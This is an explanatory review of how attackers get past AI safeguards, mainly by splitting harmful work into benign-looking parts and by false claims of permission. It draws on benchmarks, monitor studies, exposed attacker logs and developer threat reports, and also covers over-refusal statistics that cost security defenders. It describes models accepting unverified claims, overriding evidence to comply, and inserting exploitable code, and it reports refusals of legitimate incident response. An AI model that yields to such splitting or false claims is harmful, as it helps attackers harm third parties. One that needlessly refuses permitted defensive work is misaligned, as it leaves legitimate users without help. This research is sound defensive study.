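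Multiple-choice questions also represent a software project poorly. A weak model that receives some useful facts only has to recognise the right option, whereas someone building the photograph program has to make the face matcher accept the scraper's files and get the results into the database, and either step can fail. Sun and colleagues excluded almost half of the candidate tasks from their coding tests because some of the code, or the assembled program, did not work. The biology scores may therefore overstate how easily an attacker can combine the parts of a program, but they could also understate the gain for a skilled person, who can test the parts and ask for corrections.

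### Detecting the parts

Brown and colleagues tested whether classifiers could distinguish the split requests, which came from the refused questions, from requests that came from ordinary WMDP questions on similar subjects. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. After extra training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split requests. A real provider would rarely have such well-matched examples, so 0.76 is probably optimistic for a classifier of this size.

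The researchers then had a monitor save up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judge them together. This raised the score of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained version of Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Saving the most suspicious requests worked better than saving the most recent ones, because ordinary activity can quickly push an older request out of a short history.

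False alarms were still a serious problem despite the score of 0.86. At 90% recall, between 81% and 87% of the monitor's flags were wrong. (The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but each equals one minus the precision, the share of flags that are correct, so they must be the share of flags that are wrong.) A provider could perhaps use such a monitor to choose accounts for closer review, but not to ban people automatically. The test also assumed that the provider could link all of an attacker's requests to one user, which the later monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues does not require.

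### Newer agents given whole and split tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents carry out tasks, instead of asking multiple-choice questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) contains 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated company with a database, file storage and a code repository. An agent received each task either whole or split into parts, about six on average, and started each part with an empty conversation history. It succeeded only if every required change had occurred by the end, which the researchers checked mostly with automatic tests.

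They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Six of the seven gave broadly similar results. The exception was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model that refused much less:

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, six agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Full success, six agents | at most 3% | 43–68% |
| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Full success, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

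An agent counted as refusing a split task if it refused even one part. At least two-thirds of agents' failures on split tasks were mistakes, such as using one of the company's services incorrectly, rather than refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, so the lower success rate is not evidence that the larger models were safer.

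To show that the tasks were hard, the researchers gave them, unsplit, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, which completed none of them. But this is a very weak baseline for 2026. Someone who can split a task could give the parts to Qwen3-Coder-30B on a private machine and complete 32% of the tasks. The other six agents completed 11 to 36 percentage points more. One of them, GLM-5.3, also has public weights, so an attacker with enough computing power might not need a service with safeguards.

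The number of parts that were truly benign is also uncertain. Three small safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts benign when given each one separately. If the rest were spread at random over tasks with six parts, about one task in six would contain a part that looked harmful. More importantly, a part that looks harmless to a small classifier may still be one a provider should refuse. The study has no matched requests from honest users, so it doesn't measure how many such requests a stricter agent would refuse.

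Almost half of the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime, so they mostly test whether an agent will *act* in somebody's systems. All the parts of a task change the same systems, so the company that owns those systems could notice the combined effect in its records, even if the agent sees only one step. When a user asks for a scraper and a map display and assembles them at home, nobody has records that would show the combined effect.

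### Routine changes that add up to a security hole

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) uses tasks closer to everyday programming. In its scenario, someone who can assign work to a company's coding agent, such as a malicious employee, writes three tickets (short work orders) for changes to a web application. Each change looks routine, but together they leave a security hole. The benchmark contains 199 such sets of tickets. After the agent finished each set, an automated program tried to exploit the hole in an isolated copy of the application. The researchers rechecked 100 of the reported successes by hand, and all were real.

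Nine coding agents from six companies left an exploitable hole in 53% to 86% of the cases, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the lowest rate and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 at the highest. The agents refused only twice across all these runs.

For four of the agents, Steinberg and Gal also put the whole change into one request. The share of vulnerable results fell to between 0% and 20%. The two Claude models mostly refused, while the two OpenAI models usually wrote a secure version of the feature. Writing the secure version seems the better response, because it gives an honest developer a working feature without giving a saboteur the vulnerability. Counting only refusals would therefore make the OpenAI models look less safe than they were.

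The comparison depends on how obvious the single request's purpose was. Steinberg and Gal describe it as an ordinary ticket that did not ask for a vulnerability, but they reproduce a refusal in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the request explicitly asked for one. If some single requests made their purpose that obvious, their clearer wording explains part of the gap between whole and split tasks.

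The researchers also tested whether the agents failed only because they had no memory of the earlier tickets. Keeping all three tickets in one conversation reduced the share of vulnerable results by 23 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that memory closes about half of the gap between split and direct requests, but their own figures for these four agents imply only about 4% to 35%. An agent can apparently have access to every part and still not recognize what the parts do together, so giving a safeguard more history will not help much unless it also examines the combined result.

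The rates of 53% to 86% do not show how often such sabotage would work in an ordinary company, because the researchers started with about 400 sets of tickets and kept only those that reliably produced a security hole. They also did not test honest tickets of similar difficulty for comparison. Coding agents sometimes write insecure software by accident, so some of the successes may be due more to such errors than to the splitting. Neither 2026 benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse more once a user's behavior has raised suspicion.

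Steinberg and Gal got better results from checking the finished code. When they asked models to review the combined changes as a senior engineer would, the reviewers approved about a quarter of the exploitable ones on average. When they told five of the reviewers to look for weaknesses as an attacker would, the share approved fell to between 3% and 18%. With these instructions, a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, caught 88% of the vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged 4.6% of 608 real code changes from GitHub. Nobody had designed the tickets to fool a reviewer with these instructions, so a determined saboteur would probably succeed more often.

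A reviewer can find a security hole without knowing why anyone wanted it, because the hole is a defect regardless of who put it there. The photograph program has no such defect, so a reviewer looking at the finished code would approve it no matter who planned to use it.

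## What attackers' logs and developers' threat reports show

Experiments on split tasks use imagined attackers, so they can't show whether real attackers bother to split their work. Most evidence on that comes from files that attackers leave on their own computers and from AI developers' reports about accounts they have banned.

### Logs that attackers left exposed

Coding tools often save a history of each session on the user's machine, including what the user typed. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's threat research group, published a study of attackers' session histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

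Talos concluded that refusals gave little protection, whichever product the attacker used. Its researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Attackers usually just said that the work was permitted or that the equipment was theirs, and the model went ahead without proof. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the problem is difficult because the models also have to help people whose job is to find security flaws.

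Attackers also split risky work across sessions and files, often effectively. But this was only one of several patterns in the logs, and false claims of ownership or permission seem to have been more common. Attackers don't need to split a task if one such claim, unverified, is enough to get the model's help, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues would have predicted.

The clearest example of task splitting is the Hephaestus toolkit, whose operators ran break-in campaigns over several months and succeeded mainly against targets in Southeast Asia. They divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign of refusals. Splitting the work probably helped prevent them, but the operators also avoided openly hostile language, and nobody tested whether the same models would have refused the undivided job.

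This evidence comes from people careless enough to expose their files, and more careful attackers may behave differently. Talos also describes cases instead of counting requests and refusals, and it mostly does not name the model. Its study is therefore a poor basis for comparing developers or judging their newest safeguards. Some of the cases contain no evidence about refusals. For example, a French-speaking operator who collected passwords and other secrets from vulnerable websites left instruction files for a model but no conversations.

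### A denial-of-service tool and a bulk-mail system

One attacker in the Talos logs, who seemed to know little about programming, asked a model for a tool to test a home network's protection against distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many machines until it stops working. The model asked some questions about the targets, accepted the answers and built the tool.

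The real purpose emerged during debugging, when the attacker complained that machines were not connecting properly. The machines were Android televisions, and the attacker apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected repeatedly, while the attacker insisted that the devices were virtual machines in a simulation. By that time the model had already delivered the basic functions.

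The errors that the attacker brought back revealed what the tool was for, but only after it had been built. The objections still had some value because the attacker could not maintain the software alone and had to argue for every further repair. A more skilled programmer would have finished the first version without help.

In the second case, a model built and ran a bulk-mail system over five sessions. The system's operator had tens of millions of email addresses and wanted to know which still worked. The system sent real messages that looked like routine account notices and recorded which ones arrived.

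When the operator asked about legality, the model sensibly distinguished a company cleaning its own mailing list from one writing to strangers. It pointed out that these people had not signed up for the operator's site, so a notice about their "account" would be misleading. The operator replied that the recipients were former users of the site. Based on that claim, the model withdrew its objection and called the messages' subject lines accurate.

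The project's files contradicted the operator. One set held the addresses of 20 million shoppers from a different company, and the operator had elsewhere described the sets as separate outside audiences. The model had just been discussing the sets' names, but it now suggested that they were only internal labels, an explanation the operator had not offered. Talos also found forum and blog posts from 2009 to 2011 accusing the same site of collecting its users' address books and sending invitations to people who had never joined.

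Splitting the work into separate tasks did not contribute to this failure. The model had the plan and the evidence and reached the right conclusion, but then gave more weight to the operator's unsupported explanation. A longer history would not have helped. Checking the explanation against the files, as an exporter must do after a red flag, would probably have prevented the failure.

### What attackers did after a refusal

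Models in the logs sometimes refused, and some refusals were well judged. Talos describes novices who hoped to earn rewards for reporting security flaws and asked a model to test companies' systems. The model often required proof of permission, such as a link to the company's reward programme. But it sometimes continued without proof when the novices repeated that the work was for such a programme.

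The same inconsistency appears in 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking security tester, some of whose work seems to have been legitimate. The model refused to make a form for stealing passwords, and it refused to run an attack program against a live website without written authorization. In other sessions, the tester briefly claimed ownership, and password guessing and other active attacks followed. Retrying is worthwhile when a safeguard's decisions vary this much, as in the calculations by Sun and colleagues.

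Other attackers switched to a different model. A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing. The attacker then turned to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an application's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. The refusals delayed the attacker but did not prevent the harm, because the uncensored model was capable enough.

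Refusals are more effective when the alternatives are weaker. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a researcher outside the United States who used Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, but it can also help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. Its biology classifiers blocked such requests on its better models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimated that these gave mainly clerical help.

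That estimate comes from the company whose safeguards were at issue, but the mechanism is plausible. A refusal that moves someone to a much weaker model reduces misuse uplift even if the project continues. Refusals work less well when a competitor offers a similar model with looser rules. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform serving dozens of researchers used another company's model for the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the software for this. Routing requests between services is a common programming task, and the developer had presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

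Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the September report involved the Claude Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. This is mildly encouraging, but the report covers activity only up to August 2026, and Fable 5 had been public only since June, with an 18-day shutdown in between. Attackers could also use other Claude models with fewer restrictions, so they may have avoided Fable and Mythos only because the other models were easier to misuse.

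### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of splitting in practice is an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

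The attackers built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, each of which appeared legitimate in isolation, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. They also claimed to be running defensive tests for real security firms. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

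The attackers used both splitting and a false story, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. Their tasks also differed from writing a map display or the other parts of the photograph program, which requires no one's permission. Scanning a company's network or trying passwords on it is lawful only with the owner's permission, so a model could have asked for proof and had a reason to stop if there was none.

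#### How Anthropic found it

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, described the discovery at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025. Anthropic runs several automated detection systems, including cybersecurity classifiers and pattern-matching rules like those security firms use to recognise malware. One of these systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity.

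The attackers made the parts of their attacks hard to connect. They worked through many accounts, each using separate instances of Claude for some of the parts, and sent their traffic through a network that concealed its origin. Graham testified that the parts often seemed benign but formed a malicious pattern "when put together". Investigators did much of the work of connecting the parts over the next ten days, banning accounts as they identified them.

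Linking the sessions therefore revealed the extent of the campaign, but neither Graham nor Anthropic's report describes this as the way Anthropic first detected it. Anthropic attributes the initial detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". According to Anthropic, the operation sent thousands of requests at its busiest, often several a second. No human could type at that speed, and few honest customers would send so many requests to probe other organisations' systems.

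When a committee member asked why detection had taken about two weeks, Graham cited the hidden network, the splitting of work into separate tasks, and the deception. Two weeks is fairly quick compared with many espionage investigations, but it was long enough for some of the break-ins to succeed. Detection that fast also depended on the attacker using Claude far more heavily than a small private project would require.

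### Ordinary engineering for surveillance and weapons

Most of the attackers described so far used a model against somebody's computers. The surveillance and weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are closer to the photograph program, because the model mainly helped build a product that other people would use later.

#### A national surveillance system

One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, worked with Mali's state intelligence service on a system called Lakana 360. It was designed to collect call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile networks, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. Other functions identify people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag users of encryption and produce an intelligence file on any phone number. Anthropic describes Claude as the project's main engineering workforce.

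Much of the code in such a system would be routine database and interface work. Interception can also be lawful, since many countries let the police listen to calls with a court order. But the user had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes the intelligence files. A change like that can be as small as a different default setting, but alongside the rest of the project, it was strong evidence of the system's purpose.

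Anthropic has said that the ban came too late to stop the system, but not what drew its attention to the account. The platform ran on local computers with its own AI models, so the ban ended Claude's engineering help but left the surveillance in place. The user had not hidden the project's purpose especially well, so the case is better evidence that detection was slow than that the purpose was impossible to infer. A safeguard that looked at the whole project might have identified the purpose much earlier.

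#### Guidance software for rockets

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance and control software for a rocket and longer-range missiles, and took more trouble to hide what it was doing. It concealed the product's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Some of the work, such as adapting an open-source autopilot and running flight simulations, resembles what engineers do for civilian drones. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

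Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons development, but by then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. As with the denial-of-service tool, the request for repairs contained better evidence of end use than the original programming did. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. But the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude, and it could keep using them after a ban.

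#### Whole requests and fragments

An Iranian attacker used free accounts to develop spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran, dividing projects into what Anthropic calls "individually benign web-development requests". Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the attacker broke up the work and continued it in later, smaller sessions.

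Kothamasu and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some of what the attacker obtained was plainly harmful by itself, including a keylogger. Part of the failure was therefore a failure to catch individually harmful requests, which better classifiers could correct.

Anthropic associates two other Iranian units with domestic security agencies. Claude refused when these units explicitly asked for profiles of people or for propaganda, but it often helped when they asked for surveillance software. One result was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-time tool, that collected people's identities from social networks. The refusals kept Claude from doing some of the surveillance itself, but the units could still build tools for it, which may well be more useful to a government agency with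 its own staff.

#### Buying goods for Russia

The September report also describes a case involving export controls, in which a Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and prepare tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic writes that each request seemed "individually mundane". The goods included German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), which the manager said were for civilian medical research.

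Claude helped the manager write emails to suppliers that hid the real customers, and briefings to the manager's own director that described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A supplier would have seen only the emails, but the AI provider had both, so the purpose was fairly easy to infer once somebody compared them. The provider could not have made that comparison if the manager had written the briefings without Claude.

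### How much misuse looks like this

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show what is typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classifies each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

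Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware. Including other ways of building attack capabilities raises the number to 574 (69%). Far fewer had used it in the later stages of an attack. Fifty-four accounts (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a network.

A safeguard can often recognise malware from its content alone, so most of this misuse was not subtle. The high share suggests that judging single requests better would still prevent a good deal of harm. But it probably overstates how much misuse is of this kind, because accounts that write malware are easier to detect than accounts that write web scrapers, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose malicious activity they knew in enough detail to classify.

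They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. A high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More attackers were using Claude for work inside networks they had already entered, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the increase.

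The 2025 espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group differed in how it connected the techniques into an operation that ran largely by itself. A provider that labelled each request correctly and counted the suspicious ones could have overlooked its most dangerous user. This case is some of the best evidence from real misuse that providers should examine how requests fit together.

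None of these sources measures the overall rate of misuse. Talos sees attackers who got useful help and then exposed their files, so people who gave up after a refusal would mostly be missing. Anthropic sees only the attackers it caught, so a rise in account bans next year could reflect more misuse or better detection.

Cisco and Anthropic also have different interests, which makes it somewhat more credible that both found attackers combining false claims with divided work. Cisco sells security products, and Biasini advised companies in Axios not to trust AI models' safeguards and to build their own. Anthropic has reason to present its safeguards favourably, although it did report several of their failures.

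Attackers' logs and developers' threat reports are least informative about the misuse that is hardest to recognise. Someone who built the photograph program to track protesters would have given Anthropic little reason to ban the account. If the logs later appeared online, a researcher would see four ordinary programming tasks and probably not recognise the misuse.

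## How often refusals block legitimate work

Safeguards that let some attackers through also turn away people with legitimate requests. Security staff are especially likely to be refused, because studying an attack requires much the same language and code as carrying one out. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) argues that researchers have spent years measuring the harmful help models give while mostly ignoring refusals of legitimate requests. Campbell, who works at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, led a study of such refusals using real requests.

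### A student cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Students keep a live network running while professional testers attack it, so every request was legitimate. Each conversation was a single prompt and an answer from one of three 2024 models.

| | Refused |
|---|---|
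| All conversations | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (an open model) | 6.6% |
| System hardening (closing off weak settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The overall figure represents 291 refusals. Software identified them by searching each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies, references to policy and warnings about misuse. The researchers counted flat refusals, deflections and uselessly vague advice all as refusals.

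Three of the researchers read 200 answers to check the software. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. The software flagged only 12.2% of answers overall, so the 200 must have included a much higher share of suspected refusals than the whole collection. The published agreement rate of 80% implies that about 65 in every 100 flagged answers were real refusals, and that the software missed about 5 refusals in every 100 unflagged answers. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, the missed refusals roughly cancel out the false flags, and the true refusal rate is still about 12%. The check therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion by Campbell and colleagues that their published rates are upper bounds.

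The rates for particular tasks are less reliable. A helpful explanation of a virus may well describe a file as "potentially malicious", and the software would count that phrase alone as a refusal. The 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis is therefore probably too high.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained any of 11 attack-related terms, including "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of the rest, which gives the study's ratio of 2.72. Part of the gap may be due to more sensitive tasks in the first group, because the second group is all the other prompts, although Campbell and colleagues call the two equivalent in meaning. The percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained one of the terms.

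The models seem to have reacted to more than individual words. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while one given a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning scored 0.83. Rewording a request may therefore not help a defender, who still has to ask about the attack.

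### When users said they had permission

The models refused students more often when they explained that their work was authorised. The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission to do the work, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. Campbell and colleagues suggest that an explanation may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse because attackers often make them.

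In the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos studied, claims like these often got the model to comply. This conflicts with the student data less than it appears to, because the models in that data still answered 78% of the requests that came with a claim. Talos also did not count refusals, and attackers could keep trying until a request succeeded.

The students also used models from 2024, while the logs came from newer coding agents. Developers have since changed how their models treat such claims, though not always in the same direction, as Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 shows. Each student's request stood alone, whereas in a long coding session the model has already accepted earlier parts of the work, so the next part may seem routine.

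It is unclear how many of the extra refusals were caused by the claims of authorisation. Judging by the percentages, only about 135 prompts contained a claim, and students may have been more likely to explain themselves when their request sounded like an attack. To test the effect of the claims, the researchers had a model rewrite the refused prompts without them. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or about 11 fewer refusals. But the researchers do not report resending the original prompts, some of which would probably have been answered on a second attempt. In the example they published, the rewrite also changed more than the claim. Stating one's authorisation probably did make refusals somewhat more likely, though by less than the raw gap suggests.

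The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, was for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with an attack term. That rate seems to come from about ten prompts, so it is very unreliable.

There is no evidence in the students' results or the logs that models could tell true claims from false ones. The students met more refusals even though they told the truth, and many of the attackers got help after lying. If the students' experience extends to other subjects, a relief organisation that explained why it needed to match faces in photographs could be refused more often than a security service that gave no explanation.

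### The Hugging Face breach

A false refusal during an emergency can do more harm than one in a competition. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had driven the attack (Fortune, 2026).

Hugging Face wanted AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and work out what the intruders had done and which passwords they had touched. That meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the leading commercial models its staff tried first would not do the work, because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. In a later report quoted by Fortune, Hugging Face named the models as Anthropic's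 Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work".

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept data from the attack, including stolen passwords, inside the company.

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* uses its title term for the friction that arises when safeguards meant to protect the general public get in the way of legitimate security work, and presents the case as an example. Talos says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response but doesn't say by how much. Hugging Face reported in its disclosure that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, so using AI still saved a lot of time overall. The case is good evidence that a refusal can come at a very bad moment, but we can learn little from it about how much damage such refusals do.

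OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That should help Hugging Face respond to another attack, but a company that first applies during an emergency may have to wait for access.

### False refusals in 2026

Recent models refuse few legitimate requests when developers test them without the extra classifiers that run in public products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the models, includes a test of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, with 61 malicious prompts and 61 permitted prompts that are benign or dual-use, such as analysing the results of a penetration test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times.

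| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to help in about 10 of the 610 attempts, possibly because it refused one prompt every time. Opus 5 was the most helpful with permitted requests but also refused the fewest malicious ones.

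Anthropic also tests models on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Recent models refused between 0% and 0.59% of these questions through the API with no added instructions, and between 0.34% and 1.54% in the consumer app, which gives the model extra safety instructions. Few of the policy areas have much to do with coding, so these low rates are weak evidence of how often false refusals affect the people most likely to meet them.

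#### With the classifiers switched on

The classifiers around the most capable models block much more. A blocked Fable request can go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and how often this happens depends on what a tester counts. Anthropic said it happened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, CSO reported. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, saw it on about 8% of the tasks in a combination of ten tests, mostly on science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The same article says that another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

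These figures are compatible because the classifiers hardly affected a typical user but blocked almost everything a security specialist might ask in a test. Not all the blocked test questions were legitimate requests that Anthropic meant to allow, so 100% isn't a false refusal rate. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that even routine work on detecting and investigating attacks went to Opus 4.8 in initial testing.

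Anthropic's benchmark results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner comparison, because the two differ only in their safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) noticed that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo describes the tasks as having no cybersecurity content. The classifiers may have interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, because Opus 4.8 took over interrupted tasks and could have finished some of them, which would not have lowered the score.

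#### Whether the rates have fallen

False refusals have probably fallen somewhat since 2024, but the drop can't be measured by comparing the 12.2% refusal rate from the student competition with the 1.6% for Mythos 5.1. Students wrote the first set of prompts under pressure during attacks, while Anthropic chose the second set and tested the model without its deployed classifiers. Repeating the Scale AI test on current models with their safeguards in place would give a much better comparison, but nobody has published such a repeat.

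Comparisons between models from the same company are more informative, but their results are mixed. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Anthropic also compared its classifiers on a sample of real cybersecurity sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. One reason for the improvement was a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. The company acknowledges that some people have legitimate reasons to examine compiled programs.

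Developers can sometimes cut false refusals quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, two months after release, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. This evidence is from biology rather than coding, but the size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards covered far more than they needed to.

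Cybersecurity safeguards remained strict in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everybody, and that organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for Mythos.

### Who bears the cost

A large company can often find a way around a false refusal. Hugging Face could switch models during an emergency because running open models is its business. Talos says most security teams lack the equipment and staff to do the same. Buying suitable chips can take months, and private capacity to rent is also in short supply. A small software company or a volunteer who maintains an open-source project has even fewer options, and may also lack the paperwork for verified access.

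GPT-6 Astra refuses more dual-use work for flagged users than for others, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Most customers avoid these extra refusals, but professional security testers seem more likely than typical users to be flagged by mistake, and would then get more refusals on the work that caused the flag.

#### Agents that stop partway

Campbell and colleagues worry most about agents. A person can rephrase a question or do the work by hand, but an agent responding to a break-in might fail at one step and report the job complete, though they did not test this. They also warn that an agent's standing instructions will often give it permission to do security work, which might make refusals more likely if the pattern in the students' prompts holds for agents.

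Even a low rate of false refusals can matter over a long job. In an invented example, if each step of a 50-step job had an independent 0.5% chance of a false refusal, the job would have about a 22% chance of at least one. Real refusals probably cluster in certain jobs, so most jobs would have a lower chance than this and a few would have a much higher one.

Passing blocked requests to a weaker model keeps many jobs going, but users may not realise why the results are worse. When Fable 5 returned in July, paddo writes, many users thought Anthropic had made the model less capable. An outside tester then found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

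#### Users who move elsewhere

When legitimate users give up on a model with guardrails, its provider loses their business and the chance to notice misuse. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary on the Hugging Face breach, treats the episode as a point in favour of open models because the closed models would not help.

Talos suggests that companies set up software that automatically resends refused requests to an unrestricted model. This makes sense for a security team responding to an attack, but it also makes refusals easier to get around, because the same software would work equally well for an attacker. Such tools will become cheap and common if enough legitimate customers want them.

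Talos argues that defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting a more capable model in return. That may be true of routine analysis, but it is less convincing for the hardest work, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models remain ahead of open models.

### When friction is worth its price

A provider can be right to refuse a thousand legitimate requests to stop one misuse if that misuse is harmful enough, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software could do enough damage to justify frustrating many customers. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial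 models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews AI models, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the realistic alternative to Fable was for everybody to use the weaker Opus all the time, instead of being sent back to it in about 5% of cases. Critics compare Fable with the same model without its safeguards, which he says Anthropic was never going to release to everyone. He still wants Anthropic to reduce the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

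This argument is persuasive for most users. Security specialists are no worse off with Fable 5.1 than with Opus 4.8, but they gain little from it unless they qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's classifiers fired so consistently in its cybersecurity tests that the company considers the two models nearly identical on such work.

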